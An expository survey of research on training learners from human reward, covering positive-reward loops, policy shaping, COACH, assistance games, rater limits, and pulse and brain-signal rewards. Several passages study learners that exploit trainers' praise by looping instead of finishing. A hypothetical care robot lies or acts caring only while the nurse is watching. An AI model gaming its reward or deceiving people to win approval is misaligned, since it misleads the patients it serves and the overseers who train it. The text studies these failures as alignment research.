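Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Participants could teach Sophie only by dragging a mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about it. Sophie's algorithm ignored these clicks, but they gave the researchers a record of what people were trying to communicate.

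The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but 15 of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf in front of Sophie. Sophie had not done anything useful with either, so the reward made little sense as feedback, and participants apparently meant "use this next". For eight participants, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object Sophie had used last.

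On average, 69.8 percent of the rewards were positive. Most people favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making many mistakes. Several said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. The researchers also suspected that people gave up on negative rewards because Sophie didn't visibly react to them.

Participants changed their methods as they came to understand the learner. The researchers had expected feedback to decline, as it had with Cobot, but it increased, and by the third quarter of training many participants were giving about one reward per action. Participants had noticed that Sophie was improving, even though it showed no immediate response. Many also stopped clicking on objects after correctly concluding that clicking made no difference.

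All but one of the participants taught Sophie the task, so a learner can misread some of its trainer's signals and still learn. But it then fails to use information the trainer was trying to give it. In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot to use guidance about its next action, and a new group of people got significantly better results on several measures.

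### The endless loop

A preference for praise can be much more harmful when a learner plans ahead. Suppose that a trainer wants a robot to walk to a door, and gives it +1 for each step towards the door and 0 for each step away. The task ends when the robot gets there. One step from the door, the robot can finish and receive 1. Or it can step back, step forward again, and repeat this for ever, which brings

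0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + 0 + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

| γ | Reward for finishing | Total reward for going back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.74 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.75 |

If γ is above about 0.62, the robot does better by never reaching the door. The trainer could prevent this by giving −1 for each step back, or, with γ at 0.99, by giving a reward of 50 for the final step. Either solution requires the trainer to think about how the learner adds up its rewards.

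Knox and Stone named this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and investigated it at length in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). When they looked back at 46 people who had trained learners in Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 had given more positive than negative reward, and one had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly positive reward even though their learners could not clear ten rows a game.

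They then took models of the rewards given by 19 Mountain Car trainers and had new learners maximise them with different values of γ. When γ was 1, all 19 learners did as badly as the test allowed, and when it was 0.99, 18 did. These learners collected more predicted reward than the ones that reached the goal. The researchers watched five of them, and all five went round in circuits.

The original trainers had taught a learner that considered only the next reward, and they might have behaved differently with one that looked further ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment in which 42 people taught a robot to find water on a grid of 30 squares. Each person's learner used one of five values of γ, and the higher the value, the less often the robot succeeded. In 35 of the 42 cases, the trainer's rewards added up to a positive total around at least one loop. Most people whose learners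 had a γ of 0.99 or 1 ended up giving mainly punishment. One trainer, whose learner had a γ of 0.9, said that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

Designers had already been avoiding the problem, perhaps without knowing why, by using a low discount factor (γ). Cobot used 0.7, Sophie used 0.75 and TAMER used 0, while programmers who write their own reward function rarely set γ below 0.9. A low value breaks the loop, but the trainer then has to direct the learner step by step.

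Knox and Stone found a way to keep a high γ. Whenever the robot reached the water, they moved it back to the start and let it keep earning reward, so finishing no longer ended the praise. With this change, learners with a γ of 0.99 did about as well as those with a lower γ, and they learned more about the task. Of the 19 that had fully mastered it, 18 could reach the water from each of ten squares off the usual route. When the researchers blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another, and no learner with a γ below 0.9 did.

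This result counts against the view that a learner should never maximise human reward. But the grid was small enough for the learner to recalculate the value of every square about 40 times between moves. The researchers also tried a planner that mostly updated squares near the robot, as a learner in a larger world would have to. This planner did much worse, probably because it kept returning to places where it had already received praise.

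### Whether people mean praise as an incentive

The loop also provides a way to test what people intend by praise. Someone who uses it as an incentive should avoid rewarding a loop, or at least stop when the learner begins to exploit it, while someone who uses it to say that a step was right has no reason to worry about the total reward the loop earns.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs take one step each, and responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. They also said whether a dog would like various combinations of reward and punishment overall. Using these answers, the researchers found that 36 of the 39 people had given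 feedback that would make walking in at least one loop worthwhile for the dog, by that person's own judgment.

The result held for both physical and verbal feedback. When the scale offered only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, 36 of 40 people rewarded a loop, and when it offered only scolding and praise, 35 of 40 did. The result also did not depend on a general preference for praise. The average response in the first experiment was close to zero, but a loop is still rewarded overall if its own steps receive more reward than punishment.

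In two further experiments, a single dog improved over several simulated days. People gradually reduced their rewards for the intermediate steps, but were still giving some after seven days of perfect performance. By then, the total reward for the one loop the researchers tested was no longer clearly above zero.

The strongest evidence comes from three experiments, each with 180 participants. Two used virtual dogs, and the third used a virtual child who had to keep off a white carpet. Each participant spent ten simulated days teaching one of six programs, which learned from the feedback. Four of the programs maximised reward. The other two inferred which route the teacher had in mind, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given new evidence.

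People taught every kind of program to stay on the path, but were much better at getting the two inferring programs to the end of it. The reward maximisers tended to walk back and forth collecting praise, and people did not cut their rewards in response. In one experiment, people gave larger rewards to the programs that were best at exploiting them. Simulated teachers who punished detours and gave a large reward at the house could train all six programs, so the task itself was not too hard.

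Ho and colleagues conclude that people strongly tend to use reward and punishment as communication. They designed the task so that communication and incentives would conflict, and accept that people may mix the two in other settings. They also point out that praise could hardly signal "correct" if it were not pleasant. But the experiments show that untrained people don't reliably notice when a learner is exploiting their praise, even on a grid of nine squares.

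### Policy shaping

If praise means "that was right", a learner can treat it as a label on the action. Griffith and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, called policy shaping, in 2013. It assumes that the trainer labels each action correctly with probability C. If an action has received d more approvals than disapprovals, then

P(the action is right) = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

If C is 0.8, the learner is 80 percent sure that an action is right after one approval and 98 percent sure after three. If C is 0.5, the feedback is no more informative than a coin toss, and the probability stays at 50 percent however much feedback arrives. More praise makes the learner more confident but doesn't add to a total reward, so the learner gains nothing by walking back and forth to collect it. If the task also has its own reward, the learner can combine these probabilities with what it has learned from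 that reward.

Policy shaping assumes that the right label for an action stays the same whatever the learner has been doing. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with another virtual dog. Participants had to teach it to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, different participants saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares, a fair dog that took a detour around them, or a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

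| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Fair | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog behave badly tended to praise the same step that everyone else tended to blame. People were apparently judging whether the dog had improved, so treating their feedback as a fixed label for the step would misrepresent what they meant.

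### COACH and the advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is therefore positive for an action better than the learner's normal behaviour and negative for a worse one.

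Suppose that crossing the green squares is worth 1, the detour 2 and the shortest permitted route 3. For a dog that nearly always crosses the green squares, V is about 1, so the detour has an advantage of +1. For a dog that nearly always takes the shortest route, V is about 3, so the detour has an advantage of −1. The advantage of the shortest route falls to 0 as the dog adopts it, so a trainer who follows this pattern gradually stops giving praise, and the silence then means that nothing needs to change.

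The ratings match this account only roughly. A dog that had always taken the detour was doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage would be 0. But its trainers gave it the lowest average rating, perhaps because they were impatient with a dog that wasn't improving. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour, but weaker evidence that feedback equals the advantage.

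The learning method that follows from this idea is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). After each action, it changes the numbers that determine the learner's policy, written θ (theta), by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here f is the trainer's feedback, α is the step size and π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes action a in situation s. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions getting more chances to receive feedback.

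A learner with two actions might choose the first with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)), which is 0.5 when θ is 0. With a step size of 1, one approval of the first action raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. One disapproval would instead lower the probability to 0.38, and no feedback would leave it at 0.5.

An ordinary learner of this type would use r + γV(s′) − V(s), the error in its own value function, instead of the trainer's feedback, f. That error estimates the advantage. If the trainer's feedback also estimates the advantage, the learner can use it directly and needs neither a reward function nor a value function. MacGlashan and colleagues show that under this condition the policy improves until no small change would make it better. But the learner learns how to behave without representing what the behaviour is for, so it has little to go on if someone blocks its usual route.

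Researchers used COACH to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from noisy camera data the trainer could not see. COACH allows for human reaction time by crediting feedback to what the robot was doing a fixed number of steps earlier, and it can spread some of the credit to actions before that. In one case in the same study, TAMER unlearned a behaviour because it did not account for praise diminishing as the learner improves.

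A later version of COACH, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), combined the rule with deep neural networks. The timing of feedback depends on who is giving it and what they are watching. The paper found that a delay of just over a second worked for its trainers and task, whereas the original COACH had used 0.2 seconds.

### Assistance games

Assistance games apply the same idea to everything a person does, including actions that were never meant as feedback. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published an influential version in 2016. In their game, a person and a robot both aim for what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. Suppose a tidying robot assigns equal probability to the person preferring toys in the basket and preferring them on the shelf. It sees the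 person put a toy on the shelf, which it expects 90 percent of the time from someone who prefers the shelf and 20 percent of the time from someone who prefers the basket. The probability that the person prefers the shelf rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. A frown or a reach for the off switch is also evidence. A robot that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to let the person switch it off, since the person may know that it is about to do harm. A robot that becomes certain of the person's goal loses that reason, even if it is wrong about the goal.

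### When the learner misunderstands its trainer

The main objection to all these methods is that they need a model of the person to interpret that person's signals, and the model may be wrong. A person who rewarded the empty bowl in front of Sophie meant "use this next", but COACH would have treated the reward as feedback on whatever Sophie had just done. In the first experiment with the virtual dogs, 15 of the 39 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as policy shaping assumes. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, including steps in the wrong direction. With C set at 0.8, a policy-shaping learner that received three such rewards for walking backwards would assign a 98 percent probability to backwards being right.

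People also interpret feedback based on what they think the teacher knows. Ho and colleagues describe earlier psychological studies in which praise pleased learners who thought the teacher didn't know their ability. Learners who thought the teacher knew their ability responded badly to praise and well to criticism, perhaps because praise for an easy success suggested low expectations. A program would need to represent the teacher's beliefs to make the same inference.

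One response is to design a method that works for several kinds of trainer. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) considered trainers who reward each step, those who label actions right or wrong, and those whose feedback equals the advantage. They found that the original COACH could learn a suboptimal policy with all three, partly because it ignores the discount factor γ and so gives too much weight to the distant future. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges with each kind of trainer if the trainer is consistent.

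The modified method does this by increasing the discounted total of the feedback, which brings back the earlier problem. The proof for right-or-wrong labels assumes that the learner can keep earning approval for correct actions forever. If the task ends at a door, and the trainer gives 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, the learner again gets the largest total by going back and forth instead of reaching it.

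Supporters of interpretation can reply that maximising reward also depends on a model of the trainer. It assumes that the person's incentives contain no loops the learner can repeat to earn net reward, which was false for 36 of the 39 people in the first dog experiment. The method Christiano and colleagues used for the backflip also models the trainer, and allows for mistaken answers. It first interprets people's choices to estimate a reward, then trains the learner to maximise that reward.

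A learner can also estimate a trainer's habits instead of assuming them in advance. Loftin and colleagues did this in 2014 with a method that learns how often a particular trainer stays silent after right and wrong actions. If a trainer usually scolds mistakes but rarely praises successes, silence is evidence that the action was right.

The learner has to infer both the trainer's habits and goal from the same signals. Suppose someone praises a dog for every step onto the path. The person may be praising its progress toward the house, or may only want it to keep off the flowerbeds. More praise for the same steps would fit both explanations equally well. To tell them apart, the dog would have to do something new, such as sit down on the path, and see how the person reacts.

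## Does a person's judgment remove the need to know what motivates people?

Supporters of human reward hope to do without a theory of human motives, because a trainer's judgment already draws on the trainer's own drives and values. But knowing what motivates people could mean knowing any of three things:

1. what people value, such as comfort, honesty or privacy
2. how people's brains produce those values
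3. how people's judgments depart from their values, for example when they are tired or misinformed

With a reward button, programmers do not have to write down most of what people value. They may still need to study the brain, depending on how well a learner without humanlike drives copes with new situations, which is disputed. They do need to study errors of judgment, because the trainer's errors directly affect the reward.

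### One reward for a care robot

Suppose a hospital patient is crying the night before an operation. A care robot rolls up to the bed, lowers its voice and explains what will happen in the morning. The patient calms down. A nurse who is training the robot sees this from the doorway and presses a button to give it a reward of +1.

The reward conveys that this act was good in this situation. The nurse didn't have to define comfort or know which brain circuits produce sympathy. But the reward leaves open what made the act good. It could have been the patient's relief, the nurse's approval or the soothing tone, and on most evenings all three occur together. They come apart in less ordinary cases:

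| What the learner comes to value | With a patient who is deaf | When a lie would calm the patient fastest |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's relief | Holds the patient's hand or writes a note | Lies |
| The nurse's approval | Does whatever looks caring from the doorway | Lies if the nurse won't find out |
| The soothing tone | Speaks softly to someone who can't hear | Speaks softly, whether or not the words are true |

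The nurse would object to something in every row. Even a robot that cares about relief would lie, because its training never covered honesty.

As with the dog on the path, more evenings of the same kind don't help. Suppose the learner starts by giving each of the three explanations (soothing tone, relief and approval) a probability of one third. Under each explanation, the chance of a reward is 90 percent when the valued feature is present and 10 percent when it is absent. After a hundred evenings with all three features present, the probabilities are still one third each. Then the robot tells a joke in a brisk voice, the patient laughs, and the nurse presses the button. The probability of soothing tone drops to 5 percent, while relief and approval rise to 47 percent each. No further press can count against approval, because the nurse only presses the button when they approve.

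A robot might come across a case like the joke by chance, but a programmer who wants to arrange one must first suspect that tone and relief don't always go together. That takes some knowledge of what people value, though not a complete list.

### Traits we can already name

Byrnes doubts that a human grader would add much even where grading is possible. A learner might have built-in predictors that estimate how honest each of its plans is, how well the plan follows the rules, and so on. A person could use these estimates to grade the plan, but we already know that honesty is good, so a program could do the grading just as well.

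This is convincing for one trait at a time, but less so when traits conflict, as honesty and comfort can when the patient asks whether the operation is dangerous. One answer might score 0.9 for honesty and 0.5 for comfort, and another 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights the second answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.4, but if honesty counts double the first does, 2.3 to 2.1. The right weights depend on whether this patient wants the details, how likely the danger is, and whether there is still a decision to make. A nurse can choose between the two answers without having thought about weights.

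Many judgments are like this, and nobody could list them all in advance. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) observes that people can often state a value clearly, but its meaning becomes fuzzy in a particular context. Byrnes would also approach hard questions without a list. To decide whether to care about the welfare of a simulated human mind, Byrnes would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and notice which thoughts set off an innate feeling of caring. Byrnes wants to build an AI with drives that let it do the same. A supporter of human reward would have the AI ask a person instead.

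Asking a person works only if they can recognise a good answer, and *Democratizing Reward Design* warns that users may also struggle to decide which AI behaviour fits their values. It proposes a system that helps people refine their definitions as they go, so they still have to write down some of what they want.

### When the judgment is wrong

The nurse wants patients to feel better and believes that a soft voice helps. If the nurse rewards the soft voice, that belief becomes part of the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's ends with their beliefs about how to achieve them, whether programmers write the functions or a learner infers them. Some patients find a soft voice patronising. A learner that values the voice for its own sake has no reason to stop using it with them, and further rewards from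 the same nurse will contain the same mistake.

TAMER is particularly exposed to this problem, because its learner never checks the trainer's expectations against later results.

One could try to remove the gap between judgments and values by defining values in terms of preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this prominent approach and notes that it faces many technical and philosophical problems. At the end of a double shift, our nurse may prefer whatever makes the patient quiet soonest, but few people would conclude that this is what the nurse values. They would say that tiredness had led the nurse to judge badly, which the button press does not convey.

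### Which kind of valuing should count?

Deliberate judgment is only one of the ways in which people value things. The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, distinguishes four:

- choices, or dispositions to choose
- attitudes such as desires, intentions and beliefs about what is good
- value estimates in the brain that the person is not aware of
- dispositions to treat things as valuable, such as taking pleasure in them or having an innate reward function

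A patient may refuse a sedative, believe that taking it would be sensible, and enjoy the calm if someone gives it anyway. An AI that learns "what the patient values" needs to know whether to go by the choice, the belief or the enjoyment. Butlin proposes that a set of a person's values is a good target only if a life that scored highly by those values would be good for that person.

Butlin applies the test to the innate reward function, which is arguably fundamental because people learn their other values from it. A life high in innate reward would probably include enough to eat, good relationships and little physical suffering. Some researchers think making progress in learning is itself rewarding, in which case such a life would also include knowledge and achievement, which it might otherwise seem to lack.

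Butlin also gives reasons for pessimism. In Barto's account, reward is a signal that the brain generates, so direct stimulation of the brain could produce a high-reward life. Many philosophers think such a life would not be good, just as they reject life in Robert Nozick's imaginary Experience Machine, which feeds people simulated experiences. It is also uncertain whether pleasure and reward are the same thing. People may not even have a single reward function. The brain seems to learn values through several systems, which might use different reward functions, and reinforcement learning might be a poor model of human choice.

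Measuring a trainer's bodily responses instead of recording button presses would avoid some errors of deliberate judgment. But it would also replace one kind of valuing with another, which might be a worse guide to what is good for people.

### A car that learns from a driver's pulse

*Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) used a bodily response as a reward. When a person is startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, and the pulse wave in the fingertip shrinks. Four experienced drivers each spent about 20 minutes steering a car through a simulated maze while a sensor recorded this wave. In one recording, the wave began to shrink before the car hit a wall.

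The researchers trained a neural network to predict the size of the wave, on a scale from 0 to 1, from what the driver could see. A low prediction meant a stressful scene, such as a tight turn close to a wall. On new stretches of driving, the typical error was about 0.1 to 0.19. They then trained a self-driving car in the same maze with a mixed reward:

reward = λ × (task reward) + (1 − λ) × (predicted pulse size)

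The task reward was for speed, distance or reaching a goal, depending on the experiment, and a collision cost 10 points. λ (lambda) sets the balance. With hypothetical scores for three styles of driving, and leaving collisions out, it works like this:

| Driving style | Speed | Pulse size | Reward, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 0.25 | Reward, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and close to walls | 1.0 | 0.3 | **1.00** | 0.48 | 0.30 |
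| Brisk but careful | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.70 |
| Barely moving | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.68 | **0.90** |

The real cars behaved similarly. Those trained with a mixed reward learned faster than those trained with the task reward alone, and values of λ around 0.25 worked best. Cars with little or no task reward stayed safe by hardly moving.

McDuff and Kapoor also checked whether the network had merely learned to measure the distance to the nearest wall. They replaced the pulse reward with a formula based on the exact distance, and the car did worse. They suggest that the network had also learned to recognize dangers such as turning at high speed. This supports using human reward, because the drivers' bodies supplied information that the programmers' simple formula left out, and no driver had to explain it, though a better formula might have done as well.

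But the pulse measured arousal, not approval, as the researchers emphasise. A driver's pulse could react to an exciting overtaking move as well as to a near miss. In the hospital, a patient might calm down because of kind words or a sedative, and might become more aroused when laughing. The researchers could use the signal because physiologists already knew what a shrinking pulse wave usually means, and because arousal nearly always meant danger in a maze full of walls.

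The car also had no nervous system of its own. Its reward depended on the scene in front of the camera. Under the distinction in *Reward Function Design*, that was still a reward for outward events, unlike the human social drives that Byrnes wants to copy.

### Rewards from brain recordings

When people see someone make a mistake, their brains produce an electrical response called the error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used this response to train a simulated robot arm to move a can to a target without touching other objects. A decoder estimated the probability p that a brain recording contained an error response, and the arm received 1 − p as part of its reward. The rest of the reward was for completing the task and avoiding collisions.

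| Reward | Success rate late in training | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Task success and collisions only | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus the brain signal | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| The same, plus a hand-designed reward for staying near an ideal path | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The decoder was right about 70 to 90 percent of the time for most people, which was evidently enough to be useful. The less direct routes did not surprise Kim and colleagues, because people tend to prefer robots that stay well clear of obstacles.

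The experiment can't support that explanation, because nobody watched the arm. The recordings came from Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*, whose 12 participants had seen a humanoid robot make mistakes in a different task, so their brains could not have been reacting to how close the arm came to the cereal box. For a replayed recording to carry any information about the arm, something other than those 12 people had to determine which arm movements were paired with an error response. The arm experiment shows that a learner can benefit from a signal as noisy as a brain recording, but not that the arm learned what anyone wanted.

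*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), a follow-up using the same recordings, varied the weight of the brain signal. The arm succeeded 22 percent of the time without the signal, 37 percent with a weight of 0.3, and only 14 percent with a weight of 0.5. At 0.5 it also had the fewest collisions, apparently because it had become too cautious. Like the car that hardly moved, it had a strong signal for what to avoid and too little incentive to do anything else. In the earlier study, however, the heaviest weight tested, 0.7, worked best, so the right weight seems to depend on the task and has to be found by trial and error.

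In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) measured blood flow in the front of the brain while 25 people watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. Their decoder told good performance from bad with an F1 score (a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms) of 67 percent. But the researchers had decided beforehand what counted as good, such as clearing more than 15 pipes in Flappy Bird. For a finer measure, they compared each action with the choices of ten programs that already played almost perfectly.

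*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) used brain recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot to pick up a cube. Adding the signal decoded from these recordings to the reward made little or no difference, but adding it to the learner's estimates of future reward sped up learning. The paper acknowledges that its labels may not reflect what participants thought of the robot. The decoder had learned to predict, with errors, labels that a program could already produce.

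Researchers could defend this as calibration, which means training the decoder where the right answer is known and then using it where only the person knows. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) came closer to that in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*. Error responses detected live from seven people, with 91 percent balanced accuracy, were enough to teach a robot what people's gestures meant. In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021) used error responses as evidence of what a robot arm's user preferred, instead of as a reward for the arm to maximise. A review of 13 such studies, *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, found that all took place in laboratories.

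Donoso (2026) goes much further in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposing to train large AI models on brain data. Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, argues that ratings capture only part of how people value things and that brain recordings could reveal more. No experiments support the proposal yet. It also depends on choosing which brain regions and processes to record, and Donoso expects future neuroscience to make today's recordings more useful. Interpreting a brain scan requires neuroscience that a nurse doesn't need to press a button. The further researchers go beyond deliberate judgment, the more they need the theory of the brain that human reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

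### What would decide the matter

Byrnes thinks programmers need that theory even if they keep the button, because a learner's own drives will shape what it does in situations no trainer has judged. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* is more hopeful. It accepts that people will find it harder to predict a learner whose motives are less like theirs, but offers some reassurance in how well existing systems already handle new situations, even if that behaviour comes from a mix of strange drives. This is a fair point about systems whose mistakes people can still spot and correct, but weaker evidence about a learner that acts where nobody can check.

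Researchers could test part of this disagreement now by training care robots in simulation on ordinary rewarded scenes, then testing them on cases that separate relief, approval and tone. If the robots do well after training on a random selection of everyday scenes, programmers need little knowledge of human motives. If they do well only after someone has picked scenes to rule out particular misunderstandings, their success depends heavily on that person's knowledge. Comparing these robots with ones that have a built-in drive like sympathy would test Byrnes's view more directly, but researchers would first have to build that drive.

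The value of a human grader is easier to measure. Researchers could write a scorecard of good traits, then collect difficult cases they had not seen when writing it. After a few weeks to reflect, patients could say how they would have wanted the robot to act. If the scorecard predicted the patients' answers as well as experienced nurses did, Byrnes would be right that the grader adds little.

A useful test of signals from the body would involve a choice on which people disagree. For example, one patient might want a robot arm to take a quick route to their mouth, while another might want the same arm to stay well clear of their face on the way. To pass, a brain recording would have to predict each patient's considered choice better than a button press or the average patient's preference does.

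## Can people judge fast and often enough?

A nurse can easily keep up with a care robot that needs one button press an evening. A learner that works around the clock needs many more judgments, and its developers may want feedback on its thinking as well as its actions. Raters also get tired, change their minds, and sometimes can't tell whether the work is good.

### How many raters one learner would need

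Byrnes considers the most literal form of human reward, in which people take over the job of the brain's steering subsystem. In an argument revised in 2026, Byrnes supposes that a learner running at human speed has about 10 thoughts a second. Each thought needs a reward, and perhaps dozens of other training signals. Leaving out those other signals, the learner needs

10 × 60 × 60 × 24 = 864,000 judgments a day

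A rater who makes one judgment every 3 seconds for 8 hours without a break makes 9,600 judgments. At that rate, one learner would need 90 raters. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to run 10 to 100 times faster than a person, which would raise the number to between 900 and 9,000 raters.

Three seconds per judgment is optimistic. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two very short clips. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), people rated 115 or 159 clips of a simulated robot in about an hour, including instructions and practice, which is 23 to 31 seconds a clip.

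| Time per judgment | Judgments per rater per day | Raters at human speed | Raters at 10 times human speed | Raters at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 9,600 | 90 | 900 | 9,000 |
| 5 seconds | 5,760 | 150 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 25 seconds | 1,152 | 750 | 7,500 | 75,000 |

Byrnes also expects millions of these learners to exist soon after the first one. A million of them running at 100 times human speed would need 9 billion raters, more than the world's population. The figure of 10 thoughts a second is a guess, but even if it were ten times too high, the learners would need 900 million raters.

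Paying raters is also expensive. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) paid people $14 an hour to compare chatbot answers. At that rate, 90 raters cost about $10,000 a day and 9,000 cost about $1 million. Careful judgments cost much more than quick ones. Participants spent about half an hour listing personal memories and comparing up to 15 pairs of answers, so each comparison cost at least 47 cents, while a three-second judgment at the same wage would cost about 1 cent.

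### Thoughts that nobody could read

Hiring more raters wouldn't help if they couldn't understand what they were rating. A thought in this kind of learner is a pattern of activity in an enormous network, and the learner invented some of the concepts in it. Byrnes compares the rater's job to looking at a printout of the connections in chess champion Magnus Carlsen's brain and judging how he is doing in a game.

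A reader objected that Carlsen's own steering subsystem doesn't understand chess either. In Byrnes's theory, it relies on learned predictors that translate thoughts into a few signals it can use. People could do the same job by reading such predictions instead of the raw activity. Byrnes agreed and revised the passage in March 2026 to allow for this, but he would still have a program do the grading, which would also be fast enough. Someone would still have to check that a predictor of honesty, for example, worked on thoughts unlike any it had learned from, which would require some way to read those thoughts.

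### Tired and inconsistent raters

The arithmetic assumes that a rater's last judgment of the day is as good as the first. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) warns that repetitive labelling makes people tired, distracted and frustrated. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for signs of this in three people who labelled texts in batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at first to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. Two of them also produced more runs of five or more identical labels from the fifth batch on, which is when agreement fell most steeply. The sample is small, but the pattern is what one would expect from raters who have stopped paying attention.

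An hour of rating seems manageable. Participants in the study by Kharyal and colleagues put their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but the study did not test whether people could keep rating for eight hours.

Even rested people contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 percent. They chose the same answer 74 percent of the time when they had originally called it much better, and 59 percent when they had called it only slightly better.

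Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found larger swings in numerical scores. On three occasions, one person rated the same exchange, a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello", and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PRISM, a public collection of chatbot ratings, the typical rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to more than half of the pairs of very similar exchanges they rated. Across all raters, only 20 percent of pairs differed by that much, so the people who rated many similar pairs must have been more consistent than most. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that some ratings don't express a preference at all. Few people have a view on how good a greeting is, but raters have to give it a number.

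Random mistakes are the easier kind to deal with. If five raters are each right 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. This requires five times as many raters, or 450 for one learner at human speed. Kharyal and colleagues also show mathematically that their method can recover the right order of clips from noisy ratings, as long as better clips get higher ratings on average.

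Rating errors don't cancel out when they lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Leaving out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. The researchers could not use people's background or personality to predict who would be inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen raters in advance. No one yet knows whether leaving these raters out would produce a better reward model.

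A rater can be consistent and still interpret the question differently from everyone else. One person may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean comforting. People also use scales differently. Kharyal and colleagues let participants choose how many rating levels to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12, so the same mark could be the highest on one person's scale and low on another's.

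Comparisons avoid the problem of scales, and *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* recommends ranking over absolute scores partly because people's standards drift. But a rater has to watch two clips to make one comparison, which gives at most one bit of information. Rating a single clip on an eight-level scale can give up to three bits. A rating can also show that a clip is bad, while a comparison between two bad clips shows only which is worse.

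### Work that raters cannot check

People often can't tell whether their feedback has helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this with 280 participants, who each corrected the moves of a simulated agent that collected coloured balls and had to avoid lava. After each round, the system chose a new policy that fitted the corrections, and most participants then decided whether to keep it. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

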